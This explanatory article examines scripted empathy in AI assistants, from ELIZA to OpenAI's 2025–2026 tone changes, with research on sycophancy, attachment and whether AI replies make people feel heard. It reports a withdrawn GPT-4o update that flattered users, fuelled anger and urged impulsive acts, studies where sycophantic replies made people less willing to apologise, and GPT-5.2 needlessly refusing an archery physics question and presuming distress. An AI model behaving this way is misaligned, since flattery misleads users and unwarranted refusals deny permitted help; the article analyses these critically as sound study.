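# Scripted empathy in AI assistants and whether users should be able to switch it off

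## What scripted empathy is and where it comes from

Scripted empathy is the use of stock phrases of understanding or care, such as "I hear you", "that sounds really hard" or "you're not broken", that an AI assistant produces routinely, whether or not the user has expressed a feeling. Many replies from assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude open with one. The user may be someone whose father has just died or someone whose spreadsheet formula won't work. People ask these assistants for facts, advice and code, and increasingly for emotional support. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether such language helps people or creates unearned trust and attachment, and about whether users, developers or legislators should decide how much of it assistants use.

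Empathy in modern AI assistants can be called "scripted" because their sympathetic replies tend to follow a template, although nobody writes the lines in advance. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It sorts the language of sympathetic replies into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating the feeling and giving advice. One template opens with paraphrase and validation, then alternates advice and information with further reassurance. It fitted 83–90% of the replies from three language models, and 60–83% of those from three newer models answering a fresh set of posts. Among human writers, it fitted 40% of replies by people with a psychology background and about 6% of top-rated Reddit comments. The researchers had told the models to act as peer supporters and to be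 empathic, so the study didn't measure how often this language appears without such a request. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Four layers, four replies

Caring phrases such as "I hear you" rarely appear alone, and much of the argument about them is really about what accompanies them. An editor could delete the phrases and leave the rest of the reply intact, including its warm manner. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a reply leads the reader to infer friendly intent. A patient explanation can therefore be very warm without any stock phrases.

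Agreement is a separate behaviour, in which an assistant endorses what the user believes or has done, and often it should. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that supporting a correct claim is helpful. Agreement becomes sycophancy when accuracy or good advice calls for a different response. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a social bond, such as claiming feelings, disclosing a "self" or showing a personal investment in the user.

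An example from Ibrahim and colleagues helps distinguish warmth from agreement. A user writes that they have been feeling down about everything and that they think the Earth is flat. An assistant can reply warmly or neutrally, and in either tone it can correct the belief or go along with it.

| | Corrects the belief | Agrees with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "I'm sorry things have been so low. The Earth is round, though, and I can show you how people worked that out. Or we could start with what's been getting you down." | "I'm sorry things have been so low. And yes, you've got it: the Earth is flat." |
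| **Neutral** | "The Earth is not flat. It is very nearly a sphere." | "Yes, the Earth is flat." |

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate their study with versions of only two of these, the warm reply that agrees and the neutral reply that corrects. The other two show that warmth doesn't require agreeing with a false claim, though that pair alone might suggest it does. "Yes, the Earth is flat" is sycophantic but shows no care, while the warm correction acknowledges the sadness and still corrects the claim. The other layers can also vary independently. The warm correction would still be warm without its apology, because it offers to talk. Adding "I've been worried about you" to any of the four would make the assistant offer a relationship without changing what it says about the Earth's shape.

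Studies can measure care separately from agreement if they are designed to. The scoring rubric in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) limits emotional validation to feelings, excluding the facts and who was right. Under this rubric, telling someone that their frustration makes sense earns three points out of four, without judging who caused it. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked the same distinction on replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Of the 52 replies that a human annotator had marked as both warm and candid about the poster's fault, the study's AI judges counted only 7 as endorsing the poster. By contrast, an existing benchmark's "validation" score counts most such replies as validating. A study that reports a rise in validation may therefore have measured either kindness or approval, so its definition is worth checking.

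### ELIZA, polite users and the help desk

Automated apologies date back sixty years to a program described in Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966), which he built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to imitate a psychotherapist by typewriter. He called the file of keywords and rules that produced its replies a "script". One rule in the printed script looks for "you are" (which the program has already substituted for the user's "I am") followed by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", and copies that word into the next of four stock sentences. The program had no information about depression beyond the word's place in this rule. In the paper's sample conversation, a user reports being depressed and ELIZA types "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". When the user then admits to being unhappy, the same rule produces the second stock sentence, which asks whether coming here will help.

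Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can ask about boats without seeming ignorant of them. The speaker assumes the question has a purpose, and that assumption preserves what Weizenbaum called the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood", even though the understanding comes from the speaker. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt intimacy with the program after Weizenbaum told them how it worked, and his secretary, who had watched him build it, insisted that he leave the room while she talked to it. Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur* quotes his later conclusion that brief exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". These are one man's observations, and "delusional" may be too strong a word for users who wanted privacy.

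Reeves and Nass (1996) later drew on experiments to argue, in *The Media Equation*, that people treat computers by the social rules they use with one another. In one experiment, a computer taught people some material, and then either the same computer or a different one asked them how well the first had taught. People gave kinder answers when the computer that had taught them asked, much as they would spare a teacher's feelings. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call such behaviour mindless, meaning that people apply the social rule without considering whether it fits. On that account, people can respond to a machine's sympathy without believing that it has feelings.

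Another model came from customer service, where call centres train staff in active listening and give them lines such as "I understand your frustration", which acknowledge a complaint without conceding it. *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) describes a software agent that used similar canned sentences, such as "Sorry to hear your experience wasn't better". In a test with 70 people, reported in Picard (2005), those who got the sympathetic agent behaved as if they were less frustrated than those the computer ignored and those who could only vent. So canned sympathy can work, at least briefly. But the agent was designed to recognise a frustrating situation first and to check whether the user wanted to talk, two steps that scripted empathy in today's assistants often skips.

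### How an assistant acquires its manner

Weizenbaum could have removed ELIZA's apology by deleting one line from a file. A modern assistant has no such line because it runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. Its developer then shapes its manner in several ways.

Fine-tuning is further training on written examples of the replies a developer wants. Ibrahim and colleagues collected 3,667 replies from real conversations, instructed a model to rewrite each one more warmly without changing its meaning, and fine-tuned five language models on the rewritten replies. Two passes through the examples were enough to make the models' replies markedly warmer.

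In preference training, raters read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer typically trains a second model to predict their picks, then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher with that model. If raters even slightly prefer a certain kind of reply, for whatever reason, the assistant learns to give it habitually.

Comforting openings probably do well with raters because a rater sees each reply only once. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" looks like attention to the message, and the rater can't know that the same words opened the last forty replies. The rater also doesn't find out whether the advice worked. Gueorguieva and colleagues had people each score a handful of replies without knowing who wrote them. The models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 for empathy and the human writers 3.71, and the researchers suspect that readers notice the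 predictable cadence only after several encounters. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the replies differed in much besides their openings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, more speculatively, that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer immediate emotional acknowledgement.

Raters prefer agreeable replies only modestly overall. In three public collections of human choices, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. The gap was often largest when the user was right. It also depended heavily on who rated the replies and how. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena,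 a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable reply by 23 points. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, slightly favored the less agreeable one.

Some researchers train models on the reactions of simulated users, played by another language model, instead of using raters. In one system, RLVER, about a quarter of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied that share. For every 10 percentage points they added, a small model became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to endorse Reddit posters whom the community had judged at fault. It was hardly less lenient with posters who asked to be told if they were wrong. Because the model was not shown who wanted reassurance, it became more lenient with everyone. We can't estimate the size of the effect in any product from one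 small model and simulated users, but the experiment shows how a default, the manner an assistant has when the user has changed nothing, can impose some people's preferences on others who asked for the opposite.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the assistant places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It requires no training, and a line asking for a friendlier tone can change the very next reply. Other text placed before the question can also affect the reply. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but a habit that came from ratings may need retraining, and an instruction or a control such as ChatGPT's warmth setting may only partly suppress it.

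### Trust, attachment and dependence

Weizenbaum saw a danger in how easily ELIZA kept up an "illusion of understanding", because people might then credit the program with judgement. The worry is misplaced trust, which is more trust than the assistant's reliability or its maker's interests justify. A survey in which people say they trust a warm assistant more does not show that their trust is misplaced, since the assistant may deserve it. Better evidence would be people accepting the same wrong answer more often when it comes with sympathy, or giving too little scrutiny to a recommendation that profits the company. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal as an appropriate level of trust, so too little trust also counts as a failure.

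In a study of flattery by Cheng and colleagues (2025), participants talked to an AI model about a real conflict from their past. Sycophantic replies left them surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The study varied the model's agreement rather than its warmth, and it recorded participants' intentions rather than whether they apologised. Still, its measure of harm is more useful than a rating of the chatbot because it captures a change in how people judged events in their own lives.

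Parasocial attachment is a one-sided bond with something that cannot return it. Being distressed at losing an assistant, missing it between conversations, or turning to it rather than to friends would count, but enjoying its company falls well short. Chavan and colleagues cite users of Replika, a companion app, who reported grief and betrayal after the company altered or removed features. The case of Weizenbaum's secretary suggests that knowing something is a program does not always prevent attachment.

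Dependence means continuing to want or rely on the assistant without matching enjoyment or benefit. Hours of use alone can't establish it, because many people consult a calendar every day and benefit from it. A researcher has to ask about wanting and enjoyment separately, over weeks, and check whether the wanting persists as the enjoyment fades. To show that warmth causes dependence, the researcher must also assign warmth at random, because lonely people may both choose warmer assistants and use them more.

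## How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default tone at least eight times between April 2025 and March 2026. Most users hadn't asked for a change, and the company twice backtracked within days. Users complained that ChatGPT was too flattering in April 2025, too cold in August and, by the following winter, too quick to comfort people who weren't upset.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

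On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model was flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. They changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a more serious problem than too much sympathy, in which the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

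In an early assessment, OpenAI traced the problem to training. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT to the existing ones. A thumbs-down usually marks a real failure, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

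OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' verdict, which it later called the wrong decision. A commenter quoted in Fortune guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become hateful once they are everywhere. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

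OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch and to announce even subtle changes. It also said users would be able to choose from several default personalities, reasoning that no single default could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

### GPT-5 and the end of GPT-4o

GPT-5 became the default on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe its standard style as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". Users could pick one of four other personalities, including a warm one called Listener, but that didn't satisfy people who wanted GPT-4o. On 12 August OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Three days later it made GPT-5 warmer, because users had found it too reserved and professional.

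OpenAI tried to distinguish warmth from sycophancy in its note on that change. It defined warmth as small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start", or a brief mention of the user's circumstances "when relevant", and sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. By that definition, the warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than before on OpenAI's internal tests.

The definition is narrower than OpenAI's own account of what went wrong in April. A model can encourage a rash decision without flattering anyone. "Good question" is also a strange example of innocent warmth, since it's praise. An assistant that says it by habit will say it about bad questions too. The condition "when relevant" is more sensible, and much of the later trouble with ChatGPT's tone came from warmth that wasn't relevant.

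OpenAI kept making ChatGPT warmer through the autumn. *GPT-5.1*, its announcement of the November model, described the model as warmer by default and more conversational. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo also argued for more choice because one default couldn't meet everyone's needs. The company added new preset styles, and in December it released a separate control for warmth.

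GPT-4o stayed available to paying users until 13 February 2026, when OpenAI removed it from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular purposes. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, that access lasted until 3 April 2026, when OpenAI fully retired the model from ChatGPT. The February removal didn't affect developers who used the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

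According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still picked it on any given day. The figure probably understates how much people wanted the model, because only paying customers had been able to choose it since August. It could also represent many people, since ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025. If only 100 million of them used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 100,000.

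### "You're not broken"

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and said it kept the warmer tone of GPT-5.1. The model also tended to soothe people. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026) describes Reddit users who felt "infantilized" when they asked for information and ChatGPT told them to take a breath or stop spiraling. Some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI adjusted the model's tone in January and again in February, then replaced it with GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March.

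In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the old model's tone could feel "cringe" and that the model made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". To show the difference, the company printed both models' replies to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco".

| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening** | "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." | Many people struggle with dating there, and usually not "because there's something wrong with them" |
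| **Later reassurance** | None of the likely causes means "you're unlovable" | "You might not be the problem"; "Not a personal failure" |
| **Causes the user could change** | Pursuing unavailable people, a narrow social circle, meeting people in the wrong places | Hardly any, apart from living in San Francisco |
| **Claims about this user** | May want something deeper than the average dater there | Wants authenticity and depth; is moving to New York soon |

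OpenAI says of the pair that the new model "jumps straight into the answer" without the unhelpful opening. That is only partly true, because GPT-5.3's first sentence also denies that anything is wrong with people who can't find love in the city, and the reply makes the point twice more.

OpenAI changed whom the reassurance is about. "A lot of people struggle with this" is a claim about dating in San Francisco, and a reader who never felt at fault can treat it as information. "You're not broken" responds to a fear the user hasn't expressed. People rarely deny something unless somebody has suggested it, so a reader may reasonably wonder who thought they were broken.

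The new reply is arguably more flattering. GPT-5.2's reply listed three habits that the user might want to look at. GPT-5.3's reply attributed the user's dating trouble to the city, timing and chance, said that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", and added that many people find love after they leave. This is less useful to someone who keeps choosing unavailable partners, though it may be pleasant to read. In this pair, OpenAI removed some scripted empathy but may have introduced some sycophancy. The company chose the example, and a model's answers vary between attempts, so a single pair can't establish how either model usually behaved.

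### What makes an assumption unwarranted

The San Francisco question is eight words long and doesn't mention a feeling. The person typing it could be lonely, irritated after a bad date, or researching an article about the city. A consoling first line suits only the lonely user. GPT-5.3 also assumed something, that the user was about to move to New York, but ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, and the user may well have mentioned the move in one. The question itself gave GPT-5.2 no comparable basis for assuming that the user felt broken.

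I would not be fair to GPT-5.2 to call its guess absurd.

Many people who ask why they can't find love are unhappy about it, so it is reasonable to guess that someone asking is upset. Most of the complaints on Reddit were about weaker guesses, in which ChatGPT mistook a plain request for information for a sign of panic. One user quoted by Entrepreneur objected that telling people to calm down has never calmed anyone, which would apply even when ChatGPT guessed right. Better detection of distress would reduce the wrong guesses but wouldn't address this objection.

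OpenAI's phrase covers intent as well as emotion, and another example in the same announcement concerns intent. A user asked for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 first said it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then offered some physics. GPT-5.3 agreed to help and asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance. In both examples, the older model began by addressing a danger that the question gave it little reason to suspect.

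### Where the phrases may have come from

OpenAI describes the old tone in that announcement but doesn't say what caused it, so any explanation is partly inference. The most likely cause is safety training for conversations with people in distress.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it said it was working on how its models handle mental and emotional distress. Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company, and other lawsuits over users in distress followed. On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to detect possible signs of distress more accurately and to respond in language that feels "supportive and grounding". According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the work, which led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

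This training may have spilled over into ordinary conversations, though this is an inference. The timing fits, since GPT-5.2 came out about two months later. The wording fits too, since "take a breath" is something a counsellor might say to steady someone. A developer also has good reason to tolerate false alarms, because failing to notice a suicidal user is far worse than annoying a calm one.

Even a fairly accurate model would comfort many people who didn't need it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 message in 100 comes from someone in distress, and that a model detects 90% of those but also mistakes 5% of the others for distress. Out of 10,000 messages, it would offer comfort in reply to 90 from people in distress and 495 from people who weren't.

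OpenAI's published results can't settle whether this happened, because the tests cover sensitive conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with the company's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. Those are large gains where they matter most, but a model could do well on all of these tests and still console people who had asked about archery or spreadsheets.

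Other explanations are possible. OpenAI had been making ChatGPT warmer since August, and preference training can make comforting openings habitual even when the developer has no safety motive. The link to the lawsuits is even weaker. The lawsuits may have added urgency, but OpenAI had announced its work on distress before the Raine family sued.

### Tone after GPT-5.3

Later updates mostly reduced other habits. In mid-March OpenAI cut back teaser-style endings such as "If you want…", and in May GPT-5.5 Instant began using fewer gratuitous emoji. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned at the time that even subtle changes of tone can provoke a backlash.

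The August update to GPT-5.6 dealt with agreement more directly. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the model would offer a correction when agreeing wouldn't be useful. OpenAI also wanted the tone to stay the same whether the model answered quickly or took time to reason. For users it believed to be under 18, the company trained the model to avoid romantic roleplay and to avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships, which limits relationship-seeking but not warmth.

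GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's release notes on GPT-6 through October describe charts, interactive tools and answers that begin while the model is still working, but don't mention tone. SiliconANGLE's *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (2026) reports a launch briefing on the same visual features. The GPT-5.6 announcement is therefore a better guide to how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to sound.

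### Grief after a change of personality

The anger over GPT-5 had a precedent. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some took it as a romantic rejection.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), in the Harvard Gazette, describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the Replika and ChatGPT updates. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two chatbots, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

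Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Sadness and anger about loss rose on both forums. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT posts, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These are shares of posts and can't be converted into shares of users. Upset people may post more than contented ones, and De Freitas noted that Reddit users are self-selected and include many heavy users. The researchers measured language and didn't assess anyone clinically. Some of the negative posts may have been about the new menu or the quality of GPT-5's answers rather than ChatGPT's manner, though that is less likely for posts saying that someone had gone.

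The larger rise for Replika is unsurprising for an app built around intimate relationships, but the two updates also differed in other ways. Replika suddenly removed a sexual relationship that users had been paying for. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, and it gave paying customers GPT-4o back after five days, well inside the 30-day window. The ChatGPT result is still more surprising, because some users had become attached to a product that OpenAI sells as a general assistant.

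De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security, and he doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. But he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

### Turning warmth down and having it taken away

The people in the grief study had grown used to an assistant's manner before a company replaced it with a cooler one they hadn't chosen. A user who lowers the warmth in ChatGPT's settings expects the change, can reverse it, and affects no one else. Someone who starts with a reserved assistant has no earlier companion to miss. The study therefore gives no reason to deny users a way to turn warmth down, but it does give companies a reason to be careful about removing warmth that users have come to rely on.

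A company sometimes has to remove an ingratiating manner even when users are attached to it. OpenAI was right to withdraw the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans, and it did so before many people could have grown attached to it. GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for about fifteen months when GPT-5 replaced it. If attachment grows with time, a later correction upsets users more, which is a good reason to catch an ingratiating manner before launch.

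User choice offers limited protection because OpenAI decides which options exist. People who had chosen GPT-4o lost it in February 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI announced the date. In March, OpenAI dropped the "Nerdy" style and moved everyone who had selected it to the default personality. The company now generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor, which gives users attached to the old model time to adjust before they lose it.

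## Experiments on whether AI empathy makes people feel heard

People can miss a chatbot that never did them much good, so experiments on feeling heard are a better guide to whether caring language helps. Most of them favour it. In this research, feeling heard roughly means feeling understood and cared for. In a typical experiment, somebody describes a painful situation, a person or a language model writes a reply, and the recipient or an onlooker rates it. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field. Gueorguieva and colleagues pooled 19 comparisons and reported that all of them favoured the AI replies. The average gap was 0.54 standard deviations, which means a typical AI reply was rated higher than about 70% of the human ones.

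Experts often do no better than ordinary people when their replies are compared with those of language models. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants' ratings of feeling heard averaged 5.43 for replies from language models, 4.39 for replies from ordinary people and 4.15 for replies from experts. Participants also felt more able to cope after reading the models' replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) covers a study in which clinicians compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum without knowing who had written them. The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic and 4.6% of the doctors'.

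In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people tried to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to put it into words, so the results above don't mean that people care less than machines do. Personal feedback from an AI coach helped them express it. The psychologist Mark Thornton, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, compares a model's sympathy to the average of many people's guesses at the weight of a cow. Averaging removes the bad guesses, and training on millions of consolations removes most of the clumsy ones.

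### The AI empathy choice paradox

Most of these experiments assigned participants a reply, but one study let them choose whether it came from a human or an AI (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*).

In the first of their four studies, participants read a short story and imagined themselves in it. In one story, you go to tell your father how much you care about him and learn that he has died in his sleep. Participants typed three words for how they felt, picked one of two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply that was actually written by the source they had picked. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted". Each participant did this 20 times. Five research assistants wrote the human replies and ChatGPT-4o wrote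 the AI replies, all from the same instructions.

The later studies changed the participants, the situations and the people writing the human replies.

| Study | Participants | Situations | Writers of the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | 20 imagined | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | 20 imagined | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
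| 3 | 195 students | 16 imagined, half of them happy | Crisis responders and highly rated amateurs | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults online | 6 from their own lives | Other adults online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The lead is given in points on the seven-point scale, which measured overall quality in the first study and feeling heard in the others. People chose a human more often, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they did choose. Wenger and colleagues call this combination the "AI empathy choice paradox."

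The fourth study is the most persuasive because the troubles were real. Participants described six situations where they wanted an empathetic response and chose a source for each, knowing they would later receive replies to two. The researchers had the replies written that day, and 140 people came back to read and rate them. The AI still led, but by much less than in the first two studies.

The preference for humans was mild. Participants with no preference would have chosen the human half the time. Between 11% and 26%, depending on the study, chose the AI more often than the human. Some of those choices may have been curiosity, since participants had 20 free turns and lost little by trying both decks. If so, the figures understate the preference for humans. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to explain who chose it. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that people who used AI more often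 weren't more willing to choose its empathy.

"Paradox" may also be too strong a word, since someone can prefer empathy from a person and still rate an AI's replies higher. Participants chose a source before seeing what it had written, and they may have wanted something from a person that the main ratings didn't capture. Wenger and colleagues found some evidence of this. The AI's replies did not reliably score higher than good human replies on how connected participants felt to the responder or how authentic the reply felt.

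The AI's lead depended heavily on the quality of the human replies. It scored more than 0.8 points higher than research assistants, but only 0.21 points higher than the selected replies in the third study. No study included a reply from a friend or partner, who would know the person and might remember the father.

Every writer in all four studies was trying to be caring, so the studies compare two sources of sympathy and can't show that sympathy works better than a plain, useful answer. This is a more serious gap for deciding whether assistants should express sympathy by default. Participants had also either imagined an emotional event or asked for an empathetic response, unlike someone who wants a spreadsheet formula.

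### How much survives when people know

Wenger's participants always knew who had written the reply. Other researchers have changed the label on a reply to separate the effect of its words from the effect of knowing their source.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) ran an influential early experiment, reported in *AI can help people feel heard*. People described a difficult situation and later read a reply written by either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, who had written it. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but believing that a reply came from Bing Chat made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were true, people felt equally heard by either source, according to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive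 AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. People found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that a human had used AI to help also rated the reply lower. This design isolates the effect of the AI label, but it can't show whether people would still rate an honestly labelled AI reply above one written by a person.

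The penalty isn't always large. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), advice labelled as AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower for empathy than advice labelled as human. Advice attributed to a human working with AI scored about as low.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied the true author and the label separately, which makes it possible to estimate how much of AI writing's advantage remains when it is labelled as AI. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a breakup, using a five-point satisfaction scale. Human writing labelled as human averaged 3.64. AI writing averaged 4.13 when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, so the AI label reduced its lead over human writing from 0.49 points to 0.27. This drop may overstate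 the label's effect, because the overall effect of the labels didn't meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

Telling participants that a response came from an AI erased Bing Chat's lead in Yin's experiment but reduced GPT-4's lead by less than half in Festor's. One possible reason for the difference is that Festor's participants were judging advice meant for somebody else, while Yin's had described their own troubles and may have cared more about who was listening. However, the participants in Wenger's fourth study also had real troubles, and they still felt slightly more heard by the AI.

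People can feel heard by a reply they know came from an AI, even if the AI loses its lead over a stranger. In all three studies that compared honestly labelled replies, the AI did at least as well as the human on feeling heard or on satisfaction with the advice. But people gave most of these ratings soon after a single reply, and daily use over weeks may affect wellbeing differently.

### The stock phrase and the specific account

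A reply can make someone feel heard in at least two ways, by including a caring phrase that would suit almost anybody or by showing an accurate grasp of what the person said. Wenger, in a summary on Springer Nature Communities, imagines ChatGPT consoling a researcher whose paper a journal has rejected: "you're doing great by continuing to push forward, even when it's tough." That phrase would also suit a marathon runner or a new parent, whereas "You'd already told your colleagues how good it was" would suit only someone who had praised the paper to them.

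None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of a stock phrase like "I hear you" from the effect of paraphrasing what the person wrote. The models that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied paraphrased the writer's situation in 95–100% of replies and validated the writer's feelings in 89–96%, so a reader almost always got both. If people felt heard, the stock phrase may have helped, or the paraphrase alone may have been responsible. A good test would keep the paraphrase fixed and add or remove "I hear you".

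Some less direct evidence favours the specific account. Festor and colleagues started with AI texts written to sound human and chose those that earlier readers had judged most likely to be human. These texts presumably contained fewer recognisable chatbot phrases, and they still beat the human advice.

The penalty for an AI label that Rubin and colleagues measured came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. When the model expressed only an understanding of the situation, the gap between the labels largely disappeared, according to ScienceBlog. This suggests that "my heart aches for you" loses much of its value once the reader knows that a program wrote it, while "you never got the chance to tell him" loses little. It doesn't prove that understanding alone comforts people more, since expressions of shared feeling may still comfort them despite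 losing value.

Tailoring seems to matter as well. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (2024), participants told a personal story and then read someone else's. They felt less empathy for stories retrieved from a stock of ChatGPT's writing than for human ones (3.83 against 4.01), but more empathy for a story ChatGPT wrote based on their own than for a retrieved human story (4.30 against 3.96). That advantage vanished when participants learned who the author was. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiment measured empathy for a story rather than how heard participants felt, and it included no human stories tailored to participants.

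The most relevant study is by Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, because it followed whole conversations. In the first part, 29 young Koreans discussed 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o, which also gave its own answers. Many found its sympathy generic. One complained that it was "just picking keywords" from what they had said and noticed that nearly every reply ended with a request to move on. When a user described becoming depressed during the pandemic and then having a difficult period off, the model replied that it sounded as if they had been through a lot, said it was glad about their club activities and asked to move on.

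Each of those replies might have scored well for empathy on its own. Participants noticed the pattern only because they saw it repeatedly, as most regular users of an assistant do. They still felt closer to the model as the conversation went on, despite its hollow replies. The researchers attributed this to how much participants had disclosed. If they are right, people can grow closer to an assistant even when it doesn't respond particularly well.

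Hong and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by having the model criticise and rewrite each reply before sending it, to make it sound more natural and to limit empathy to concerns that fitted its assigned personality. Among 53 new participants, feelings of closeness started 27% higher than in the first group, but the difference was no longer significant by the end. Of those whose chatbot had a personality matched to their own, 10 of 16 found it too positive or agreeable ("almost too inhumanly positive", as one put it), compared with 1 of 13 in the first group.

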